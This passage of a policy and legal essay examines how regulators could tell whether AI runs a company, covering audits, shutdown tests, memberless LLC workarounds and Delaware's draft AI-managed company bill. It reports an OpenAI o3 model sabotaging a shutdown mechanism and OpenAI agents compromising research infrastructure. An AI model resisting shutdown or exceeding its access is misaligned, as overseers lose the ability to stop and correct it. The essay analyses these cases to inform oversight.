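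Epoch AI designed its ratings for forecasting and admits that they are quite subjective. A legal threshold at level 5 would also be easy to avoid, because the research firm could stay at level 4 by having someone approve the results. As Bodkin and colleagues note, a person can do everything the definition of "leads" requires without understanding the work.

Accounts are harder to dispute, but they can mislead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, including the capital share, which is computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. If the research firm pays $10 a day for each agent and $500,000 a year for each employee, its capital share is over 99%. But a laboratory with no agents could also reach a very high share by paying for one enormous training run. Headcount is also unreliable, because Chan and colleagues expect human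 labour to become more valuable just before full automation. A laboratory may therefore keep its 3,000 people, or hire more, while AI takes over nearly everything else.

A company that wanted to report a lower figure could have employees sign agents' work, or run agents through employees' accounts, and inspectors might struggle to notice. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organizations could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents. A company could also lower its figure by renting agents from another company. The research firm's own records might then show 12 busy people and a large invoice, so a regulator would have to count the work a company buys as well as the work it does itself.

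Even an honest company may have little evidence of how automated it is. When Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's autumn assessment used far better evidence, but METR acknowledged that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. A prosecutor would have to prove a case with evidence like this, probably in open court.

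### Decisions that a human understands

People can hand most of a company's work to AI and still make most of the important decisions. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and that people decided which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI therefore looks much less automated when judged by who makes the decisions than by who writes the code.

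A regulator would first need a list of the decisions that matter. For a laboratory, Chan and colleagues suggest listing decisions to launch or scale up a training run, divide computing power between teams, or deploy a model. For the shop, the list might include large orders and new contracts. If the law contains no list, each company will write its own and could reduce the number of decisions by having one person approve a whole month's plan at once.

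The regulator must then decide what counts as a review. The literature on this question began with weapons. In 2013 Article 36, a campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a report on British weapons systems, and diplomats took it up at the United Nations the following year. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) defines it as understanding, the ability to intervene, and responsibility that others can trace to a person. The paper acknowledges that the term has no universally accepted definition, and that people who agree on the ideal disagree about how to apply it.

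The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a firmer basis in a theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons for and against acting. This suggests checking whether an approver would have refused a proposal if there had been a good reason to. An inspector could look at how often she has refused anything, or slip a few bad proposals into her queue and see whether she catches them. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test for a company's oversight systems, in which an AI tries to sabotage experiments and the company measures how often it gets caught.

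Bodkin and colleagues would test understanding directly through "comprehension audits", which resemble the oral defence of a thesis. Auditors choose a piece of research and study it without telling the team responsible, then call the team to a meeting at short notice. In perhaps ninety minutes, and without help from AI, the team must explain how it designed the work, how the code behaves and why it changed course. For each important point, at least one team member must have an adequate answer. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the rest of the industry doesn't know either. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work.

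If a quarter of the company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. But a legal test based on the share of work that people understand requires estimating that share, which is harder. Estimating it to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take 96 audits. In the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose, two auditors would together complete about two audits a week, so 96 would take them most of a year.

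Nobody has run the pilot yet, so the grading is untested. A team could also cram beforehand, so the notice has to be short and the auditors look for records from the time of the decision. The most serious weakness may be that the auditors depend on the laboratories for access and often for income.

Some evidence suggests that human review is already getting thinner. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes with signs of AI use, and 46% as many on other changes. Among accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share of changes that another human had reviewed fell below 30%. Comments are only a rough proxy for attention, and open-source projects may differ from private laboratories. Still, the volume of code from a typical regular contributor had nearly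 tripled, and reviewers are unlikely to have kept up.

### Twelve people and 40,000 decisions

Suppose the research firm's agents send 40,000 decisions a day to its 12 employees for approval. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the employees have 12 × 8 × 3,600 = 345,600 seconds in total, or 8.64 seconds per decision. That is only enough time to read a headline and click a button. The log will still record human approval of everything the company did, which might well keep the firm outside the research offence in the British draft.

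If a proper review takes five minutes, the 12 can review 1,152 decisions a day, or 2.9% of the total. The firm would need 417 people to review every decision.

The firm could have another AI sort its 40,000 decisions and send the 1,000 most important to humans, who would then have almost six minutes for each. This is a reasonable way to run a company, and better than having humans click through all 40,000. But the sorting AI would determine which decisions humans see, and agents would make the other 39,000 alone. An inspector would have to sample from those 39,000 to find out whether the sorting works.

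The firm could also argue that 40,000 is the wrong number. Bodkin and colleagues audit whole "contributions", which may each involve hundreds of agents running at once, and they hold whoever directed the work accountable for all of it. If the 40,000 decisions belong to 48 projects, each employee answers for only four. A good researcher can understand four projects, but she may not be able to explain the code written by the nearly 17,000 agents working on them. An audit would probably show quite quickly whether she can.

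So the nine seconds are strong grounds for suspicion, though not quite proof. That pace also exposes the 12 employees to blame. Each puts a name to more than 3,300 approvals a day, and if one of those decisions causes a disaster, investigators will find the name in the log. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, in which a human is accountable for a system they can't understand or control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact of a crash, and here the employee protects the company by absorbing the blame.

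A ban that punished whoever signed would make this worse. The person who decided that 12 people were enough for 200,000 agents is much more to blame, and may never have approved an experiment. Bodkin and colleagues try to avoid scapegoats by making the whole team responsible for understanding its work and forbidding retaliation against anyone who fails. That approach is hard to combine with a criminal ban, because someone who faces up to 20 years in prison under the Sanders bill is unlikely to tell an auditor that she did not understand what she was approving.

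### If the staff stopped work

An inspector can also test whether a company needs its people by seeing what happens without them. The test has to last more than a few days, because even a vending machine can run that long unattended. The inspector should check whether the agents are still managing the company, by starting new projects, recovering from failures and dealing with suppliers, or only finishing work that people had already given them.

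A strict version of the test would count everyone the company depends on. Chan and colleagues mention a measure of how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. No AI company is close to sustaining itself this way, since people still build chips and run power stations. It makes more sense for a ban to count only the company's own staff and any contractors who make decisions for it.

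The laboratory would probably stall within days. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so many agents would soon be stuck or heading in the wrong direction. The shop might run for weeks if its manager is better than Luna at noticing problems without being prompted. The research firm could continue until it reached a spending limit or its rental contract expired.

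A full rehearsal, with 200,000 research agents left to work alone, would be the best evidence, but it would be expensive for the laboratory and seems unwise. Inspectors could start with the logs from public holidays, strikes and office closures. A company that expected this could make itself look less automated by having its staff queue fewer tasks before public holidays.

A company could also install a switch that halts every agent unless an employee presses a button each morning. The company would then stop without its staff, so it would technically no longer count as automated. The switch is a good safety measure, and a regulator might want to require it. But the test was meant to find out whether the company depends on human judgement, and pressing the button only requires someone to be present.

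### A named human who can stop it

Legislators may care less about who does a company's work than about whether anyone can stop it. To check this, a regulator needs the name of the person responsible and evidence that this person has the authority, the passwords and enough information to know when to act. Koch and Wellbrock recommend that small companies write a one-page charter for each agent, naming its human owner and the shutdown procedure. Such a charter is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the owner can shut the agent down. A company could write the same charter even if the owner had never tried the procedure, or could not use it without the consent of a board that would never give it.

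OpenAI has shown that people can stop a large part of a laboratory's work, but only after they notice a problem. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI reported that other research continued.

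OpenAI's restriction of its Astra model shows why "stop" needs a careful definition. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra because the model might have hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for this class of models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. But researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. This was fine for OpenAI, which wanted to restrict one model. A regulator who wanted to stop the company would have to watch the chips as well as the model, and should ask for a live demonstration.

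All three invented companies can pass a test that requires a human who can turn the company off. The tea seller can cancel her AI subscription in a minute, and the research firm can cancel its rental contract. The laboratory's managers could also shut it down, though they would need more time and people. A company can therefore be almost entirely automated and still pass.

### Where the tests disagree

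| Test | Laboratory | Shop | Research firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by AI | 26% to 95%, depending on the measure | Nearly all, apart from packing | Over 99.9% of hours |
| Important decisions that a human understands | Most, if people still choose the projects and launches | All purchases over $1,000 | About 3%, at five minutes each |
| If the staff stopped work | Stalls within days | Runs for weeks | Runs until the money or the contract ends |
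| A named human can stop it | Yes, with some effort | Yes, in a minute | Yes, by cancelling the contract |

A regulator who judged companies by how much of their code AI writes would call the laboratory, the shop and the research firm automated. One who looked for a human with the power to stop the company would call none of them automated. If the test is whether the company can run without its staff, the shop and the research firm count as automated and the laboratory doesn't.

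Only the test of understanding singles out the research firm, and even that result depends on the shop owner's approval limit. If she raised it to $10,000, she might approve nothing all year. Understanding is still the best of the four tests for whether people are in charge, but it is also the hardest to measure.

### Why a ban needs a second condition

None of these tests measures danger. The shop is more automated than the laboratory by almost any standard, but its likely mistakes, such as ordering too much tea, would do little harm. The laboratory still depends on people at every important step, yet it is a far more plausible place to build a superintelligence. A superintelligence ban that applied to companies only because they were automated would close the shop without restricting the laboratory.

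The numbers would also change too late. Suppose AI does 59 of 60 research tasks, and people do only the last, choosing the research direction. When AI takes over that task, its share rises from 98.3% to 100%. A regulator might not notice such a small rise, although the change could dramatically speed up the company's progress. Chan and colleagues warn about this problem, and add that many of their metrics only record automation that has already happened. They also say that companies might understate their figures for fear of government intervention, as they surely would if a high figure meant dissolution.

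A measure of scale would exclude the shop. If every agent works around the clock, the research firm gets 600,000 eight-hour agent-workdays per day, the laboratory gets about 9,300, assuming OpenAI's ratio, and the shop gets three. Licensing proposals often use spending or revenue instead, which are easier to audit but provide less information about what the agents do.

Scale alone isn't enough to decide which companies the ban should cover. An insurer might use 200,000 agents to process claims, with very few staff and no prospect of producing a superintelligence. The ban would also need some measure of capability, such as how well the agents do AI research, and inspectors would have to test the agents working together. A laboratory with thousands of human researchers could still not count as automated, so a ban on dangerous systems would be needed as well.

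Any such threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of whom doubted that anyone could draw a useful red line for automated research. One researcher argued that the more concrete the line is, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. This is a good argument against convicting a company for slightly exceeding a limit on the number of agents it runs, but a weaker one against using numbers to decide which companies to inspect.

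Inspections could be triggered by a company's scale and capability, and inspectors would then check whether anyone understands the work. In an extreme case, they would need fewer than 96 audits. If a company's staff understood half of its projects, five random audits would all fail only about 3% of the time, so five failures in a row at the research firm would be hard to explain as bad luck.

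## Whether existing company law lets AI run a company

Company law usually requires a human name on certain documents but rarely requires that person to make the decisions. A research firm might therefore be complying fully with company law even if inspectors found that nobody there understood its AI agents' work.

### Human directors

Most large American corporations are incorporated in Delaware, whose corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person (a human being). A board needs only one director. British law requires at least one human director. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article in favour of AI managers, accepts that current law reserves the management of corporations for natural persons.

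Some companies have announced AI appointments anyway. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) lists several, including Tang Yu, the chief executive of a Chinese IT company, and Aiden Insight, a non-voting observer on the board of an Abu Dhabi holding company. Romanova finds no country with rules for autonomous AI in corporate governance. An AI could draft all of a Delaware board's resolutions but could not vote on them.

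Human directors also have duties to act in good faith and keep themselves informed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that directors ought to know even about AI agents that staff use without permission. A director who approved thousands of AI decisions without reading them would probably be in breach. But directors generally owe these duties to the company, and the people who sue over them are mostly shareholders. Shareholders who wanted an automated company are unlikely to sue over its automation.

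Software could also give instructions to nominee directors, who lend their names to companies and do what they are told by whoever hired them. The law professor Lynn LoPucki writes in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that following instructions in this way is illegal almost everywhere but common. Journalists found two people who were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies.

LoPucki doubts that Delaware requires even a nominee. The statute puts a board in charge of every corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's founding certificate. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate abolished the board and handed management to another company. The state accepted the filing. This is weak evidence, because a filing office mostly checks that the papers are in order, and a court might still require a human. But LoPucki also cites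 several corporate law scholars who regard the board as optional.

### Limited liability companies

A limited liability company, or LLC, doesn't need a board. Its owners, called members, sign an operating agreement that determines who decides what, and the law mostly enforces it. Other companies can be members or managers, but software cannot, because the law treats it as property. The agreement can still oblige the company to do what the software decides.

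The owner of the invented tea shop could adopt such an agreement today. As the only member, she could also change it at any time, so a human would still have final control. The legal dispute is about what happens if she leaves the company.

### Bayern's company without members

In his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a "personless corporation" as a thought experiment about what kind of thing a corporation is. The company buys back all its own shares and so ends up with no owner.

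Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, turned the idea into a set of instructions. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from the fact that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank account. The software behind a network of vending machines could take payments, hire people to refill the machines and keep going indefinitely. To give such software a legal identity, Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, proposes four steps:

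1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the system needs.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members.

The company that remains is still a legal person, but software makes its decisions. The software does not need to be especially sophisticated. If someone sued, it would have to hire a lawyer to keep the company from losing by default, unless the founder had arranged for one in advance.

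The fourth step is the controversial one, because under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model text that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that an operating agreement can override this rule, since it is not on the act's list of rules that such agreements cannot change. He adds that a dissolved company still exists while it winds up, which can take years. The winding-up period would not help an AI laboratory much, because the company is supposed to use it to settle its affairs, and a new training run would be hard to justify as part of that.

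Bayern's main critic is Matthew Scherer, who raised his objections in a series of blog posts and in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Bayern says they rest largely on statutory definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", which Scherer takes to mean that a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for periods without members. Virginia even lets an LLC start without members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last one. Scherer also noticed that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", but this proves little because companies there have managed other companies for decades.

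Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. But legislators who allowed companies to have no members were thinking of ordinary gaps, such as when a company is waiting for its first owner or a family is settling an inheritance. A judge could reasonably decide that the rules cover a gap of a few months but not a company meant never to have members again.

Scherer's more basic objection is that courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern replies with an example in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who owns it and sue. Bayern asks whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money if the court dissolves the company. It isn't clear that anyone has been wronged. This is a good reason not to undo the sale, but a judge could let it stand and still order the company to close.

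Founders may not need to win this argument, because there are ways around it. LoPucki also doubts that the statutes allow LLCs to exist without members, but accepts that a pair of companies would work. The founder creates two LLCs and binds both to follow the software. Each LLC becomes a member of the other, and the founder leaves both. Each then has one member, as the statutes require, and neither member is human.

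Bayern's other workaround keeps human members but makes them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, and the operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Eleven no votes are enough to block a change, so the founder pays twenty members to vote no every time. A law requiring every LLC to have human members would not affect this company.

### Why LoPucki thinks governments can't fix it

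Bayern sees little harm in AI-run companies, because software can already do nearly everything they could do with the help of one willing human. LoPucki thinks that human matters, because a person might refuse to do something cruel, or worry about prison or what friends will think. He argues that a company without one can be more ruthless, harder to deter and far easier to copy, and he expects such companies to be most successful in crime. Bayern calls this reaction "honest horror" and leaves the overall dangers for another time. Nobody has tested LoPucki's prediction. The AI-run shops with a public record sell goods such as candles and coffee, and they mostly struggle to do so.

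LoPucki has more evidence for his argument about governments. A company can incorporate almost anywhere and do business almost anywhere else, and the law of the place where it incorporated still governs its internal affairs. Governments compete for incorporation fees, which supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. A state that outlawed control by AI would lose companies to one that didn't, so LoPucki concludes that states won't try, and that it would make little difference if some did.

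He imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning companies that algorithms control. If such a company has a copy in each, the expected number of survivors is one. The founder needs only one copy to survive, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, if the ten decisions are independent. Real governments copy each other's laws, which could raise or lower this figure.

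LoPucki's main example of failed reform was a bill to make American companies disclose their real owners. By 2018, versions of it had been before Congress for nine years, and he cited an estimate that the 2016 version had a 1% chance of passing. Congress did pass a disclosure law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021, so reform was less hopeless than he thought. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, which left the law covering few of the companies it originally covered.

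Bayern has moved towards LoPucki's position on this point. In 2015 he wrote that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked the idea. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he said that regulators would find such structures very hard to prevent, because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to build them.

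Even if both arguments are correct, governments could still regulate what these companies do. The internal affairs rule covers matters such as who manages a company and who votes. It doesn't give a company from Delaware or the Seychelles a right to train a prohibited model in California. Bayern himself stresses that a state can regulate, sue or dissolve a company without members just as it can any other company. Congress could also override state company law, but not the law of the Seychelles. Competition between jurisdictions is therefore a much bigger problem for a rule about who may control a company than for a ban on dangerous work.

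### Wyoming and Tennessee

Some states, by contrast, have welcomed the use of software in management. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that runs its affairs partly through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out agreed rules automatically. For instance, a smart contract might release money once enough members have voted for a project. In 2021, *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reported that several states were considering changes to accommodate completely automated businesses.

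Wyoming passed its statute in 2021. An LLC there becomes a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) by stating in its articles of organization that it is one. The original text let founders choose an "algorithmically managed" company, run by smart contracts instead of managers, as long as the contracts could be updated. Wyoming dropped that option in 2022 and gave management to the members, either alone or together with smart contracts. Tennessee passed a similar statute in 2022 that lets founders choose between management by members and management by smart contract.

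These laws permit less than their names suggest. Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021), a law firm's guide, explains that Wyoming's ordinary LLC statute still applies to everything the DAO rules don't address. That statute gives the last member, or their legal representative, 90 days to name a successor, so a founder who left a Wyoming DAO would face much the same argument about the fourth step as any other founder.

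A smart contract is also a poor substitute for a manager, because it follows fixed rules that members can read in advance, whereas an AI agent decides what to do as it goes along. But a founder could write a contract that acts on an agent's instructions, or give agents voting tokens. The forum post *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* suggests that some state laws may be broad enough to let AI systems with a majority of the votes elect another AI as the company's administrator. Legislators wrote these laws for cryptocurrency investors and probably never considered this possibility. Delaware's draft bill for AI-managed companies would address it directly.

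### Denying personhood to AI

Other states have laws against AI personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines those in Idaho and Utah. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* describes Utah's law, which bars state officials from granting AI any form of legal personhood.

Laws that deny AI legal personhood, such as Utah's, would stop a court from declaring that a chatbot can own a house, but they would not stop an LLC controlled by a chatbot from buying one. In Bayern's four steps, the founder never asks anyone to recognize the software as a person. The state registers the company as it would any other, and the company is the legal person while the software remains property. A Utah official who knew that an AI made all the company's decisions could still register the company without granting the AI any legal status.

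A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have barred AI from serving as a director, officer or manager, but a human chief executive could still have done whatever an AI recommended. LoPucki wants to prohibit algorithmic control, which he defines as an algorithm making a company's decisions "without human participation". A human nominee who approved 3,000 of the algorithm's decisions a day would arguably be participating, so the prohibition might not apply.

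### Who answers for what an AI does

One advantage of treating AI as property is that a company can't easily blame it. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument, as Blycha and colleagues note, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

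California has put a similar principle into a statute. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame.

Both rules work well when a solvent company has humans in charge. Air Canada could afford C$812 and has managers who want to avoid losing another case. A company without members might have spent all its money on computing, in which case the victim would want to sue the founder. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes it as a challenge to hold even a founder who still runs the business liable for what autonomous agents do.

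Bayern thinks founders could still be liable for their own negligence, such as releasing an unreasonably dangerous system, because limited liability doesn't protect them from those claims. LoPucki expects founders to use AI-run companies to avoid liability. If a founder tells the software only to maximize profits and it later commits a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended it. Both could be right, since negligence is easier to prove than criminal intent. It therefore matters whether recklessness is enough for a conviction under a ban, as it is under the British draft for developing a superintelligence.

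### A defendant with nobody behind it

A ban could apply to companies without any change to their legal status. Courts already fine and dissolve companies. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for allegedly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A company run by software could be sued in the same way, and a court could seize its chips and money.

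But no court could send it to prison, and the Sanders bill and the British draft rely in large part on the threat of prison. That threat works only if somebody inside the company fears it, which company law doesn't guarantee. The law allows the nominee director and the thousand powerless members, and quite possibly the two LLCs that own each other. Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre call a company with no human in real control a machine corporation, and a founder could probably create one without breaking any rule of company law.

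A ban would therefore need its own rule about who is responsible. German law has a limited precedent, which LoPucki mentions in a footnote. Shareholders of a German limited liability company who knowingly, or through gross negligence, let an ineligible person manage it must compensate the company for the damage that person causes by violating a manager's duties. Legislators would have to extend the rule to cover software and damage suffered by outsiders. The extended rule would give founders a reason not to take the second of Bayern's steps, when they are still members of the company and a court can find them.

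## New legal forms for companies managed by AI

A founder who wants an AI to run a company permanently has to use one of the workarounds that Bayern and LoPucki describe. Delaware is considering a simpler option, a type of company whose official manager is an AI agent. Its draft bill calls this an artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

The idea grew out of discussions at Delaware's AI commission. According to Government Technology, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that an agent could raise money or buy companies, but probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Delaware News, the state's press service, announced a resolution that gave the commission until January 2026 to draft legislation. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June.

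*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that nobody had introduced the Delaware proposal in the legislature by 19 November. Lawmakers will probably consider it when they return in January, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. It would need three-fifths of the votes in each house because it includes a tax.

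One chapter of the draft creates the AIC. Another creates a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which companies can test something new under supervision and with exemptions from some of the usual rules. For now, AICs could exist only inside the sandbox. But the news site Spotlight Delaware reported that Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission she wants to move the company chapter into ordinary law if the tests go well. Safeguards that appear only in the sandbox chapter might then no longer apply to AICs.

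### Getting into the sandbox

An applicant must be an organization formed under Delaware law. It must describe what it wants to test, the risks to the public, its plan for winding down, and its emergency measures for stopping the agent. It also lists the state rules it wants to be exempt from. An agency can veto exemptions from the rules it enforces, and nobody can get an exemption from criminal or consumer protection law.

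A committee of ten voting members decides on applications: the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI commission, two lawyers, two people with experience of AI, and two further appointees of the Secretary of State. The Secretary of State has ten business days to review an application, and the committee normally decides within 30 days of receiving it, though it can take longer. Thirty days might be enough to vet the invented tea shop, but METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so the committee would have to accept many of an AI laboratory's claims without checking them.

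An AIC in the sandbox can test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and entities don't include individuals. The tea shop could therefore supply cafés but not sell tea to individual customers. The invented research firm, with its 200,000 agents, could comply by selling its results to laboratories. The rule protects consumers from a bad deal, but a dangerous AI could also harm people who have never done business with the company.

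### The manager and the member

The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts to achieve "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". This definition fits a shopkeeper like Luna better than a research agent, which may choose its own projects, so a lawyer could argue that its goals are not predetermined. The manager is "the AI agent" that the owner designates. If 100,000 copies run a company together, it is unclear whether they are all the manager or only one is, with the others as its tools. The British draft ban leaves a similar question open.

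The draft does avoid the problem of deciding when a company counts as automated. An AIC must state in its founding certificate that an AI agent manages it and include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation in its name, so officials don't need to measure how much code AI writes. The draft also requires an AIC to stay automated. If it loses its agent, the owner runs the business while finding a new one, and a court can dissolve a company that has had no agent for 30 days.

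That owner is the AIC's only member. The company chapter would let a human or a Delaware company be the member, but the sandbox requires the member to be an entity. The AI agent doesn't own anything, although Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes the scheme as giving an agent "its own legal entity". The profits belong to the member, who chooses the agent and can retrain it.

An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, so nobody can build a chain in which one AI-managed company owns the next. An AIC also dissolves as soon as it has no member, and its operating agreement can't change this. This rules out Bayern's memberless company, which depends on overriding such a rule. But the member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and software might control that LLC through one of the arrangements in the previous section. The committee would ask for the names of key personnel and could refuse the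 application. The draft requires the member to have a human representative, who might only pass on instructions, but it doesn't require a human to ultimately control the member.

### Purpose, records and presumed knowledge

Each AIC files a statement of purpose, a "reasonably detailed" description of its business, and has legal powers only within that purpose. If the tea company's agent started training language models, officials could suspend the test, a court could dissolve the company, and the member might be liable for the damage. The member can amend the statement at any time, but in the sandbox officials can still suspend a company for going beyond its approved application. If AICs later became part of ordinary law, a member could avoid the limit by filing an amendment.

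The agent must document "any action" it takes in a signed record, and an electronic signature is enough. In the sandbox, the member must keep the test records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the test ends. At 40,000 decisions a day, the research firm would produce about 29 million signed records in a two-year test. No one is required to read them before an accident, though investigators could search them afterward.

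The public could not read the records that the committee obtains, because they are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials may share them with federal agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries, which is more useful for enforcing a ban than publication would be. But without public access, independent researchers couldn't check whether the committee had missed something.

The most original provision, § 81-103, covers an AI's state of mind. Courts often need to establish what a defendant knew or intended, which is difficult when a neural network made the decision. The draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen. An agent trained on much of the internet can derive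 many facts, so its company would struggle to plead ignorance of a well-known danger. The presumptions don't extend to the member, who can still claim not to have known.

Presumptions of intent would probably be of little use in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because jurors might have thought they had to presume that the defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts. Prosecutors enforcing a criminal ban would need evidence of intent, or an offence that doesn't require it.

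### When the member has to pay

Under the draft, the member's limited liability depends on whether the company is "adequately capitalized". An AIC meets this test if it can pay its debts as they fall due, can continue in business, and has enough capital for what it does. Its assets must also exceed its debts by more than a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or assets close to cash. If the AIC met these conditions when the agent acted, nobody can hold the member liable merely because the company was the member's agent or instrument.

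The member can still have to pay if it:

- used the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, which the draft defines to include violations that the member should have known about;
- caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose;
- took money out of the company knowing that this would leave too little capital;
- did something wrong itself, such as training the agent carelessly.

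Suppose the minimum is $1 million, and an AIC has $3 million in cash and no debts. Its agent breaks into a hospital's network and causes $50 million of damage, which the member had no reason to expect. Under the liability rule, the hospital can claim the company's $3 million but nothing from the member.

Other provisions suggest a different result. They require the member to add whatever money is necessary "to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and they let creditors enforce this duty. After the attack, the company owes $50 million, so it would need assets of more than $51 million. The member would have to add more than $48 million, which would leave it with almost no limited liability.

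This can't be what the drafters want. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer and principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive for companies to take part. A court would probably look for a narrower reading of the duty to add money, but the legislature would do better to fix the text first.

The hospital could also argue that $3 million was never enough capital for a company whose agent could attack hospitals. If the court agreed, the member would lose its special protection. This argument gets stronger as agents become more capable. Even if the hospital won against the member, though, it may not recover much. The applicant also has to show that it is adequately capitalized, but if the same minimum applies, that might mean little more than another $1 million. The member's owners normally have limited liability of their own.

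### Stopping an AIC

An applicant must swear that it has the "technical and operational ability" to terminate its agent when the test ends, or sooner if officials suspend it. The committee must also judge whether the plan for ending the test is good enough. But the draft doesn't define what terminating an agent involves or require anyone to demonstrate a shutdown. A member might switch off the manager while copies of it keep running on rented chips.

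*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes experiments that show why a demonstration would be useful. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that they were the only copy and would never run again, those that had already resisted shutdown did so more often. The experiments were artificial and the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how an AIC's agent would behave. But a member that has never tried to stop its agent under realistic conditions can't be sure that what it is swearing to is true.

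Delaware's officials would have unusually broad powers. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve if it harmed the state's interests or if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the member was breaking the law or about to do so. The member could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General or a creditor could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital, acting outside its purpose or breaking the law.

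Dissolving an AIC does not by itself switch off its agent. A dissolved AIC can continue in business for a reasonable time to get a better price for its assets. This makes sense for a company with a warehouse full of tea to sell, but an AI laboratory could do a lot of research in that time. The sworn promise to terminate the agent is therefore a more important safeguard than dissolution.

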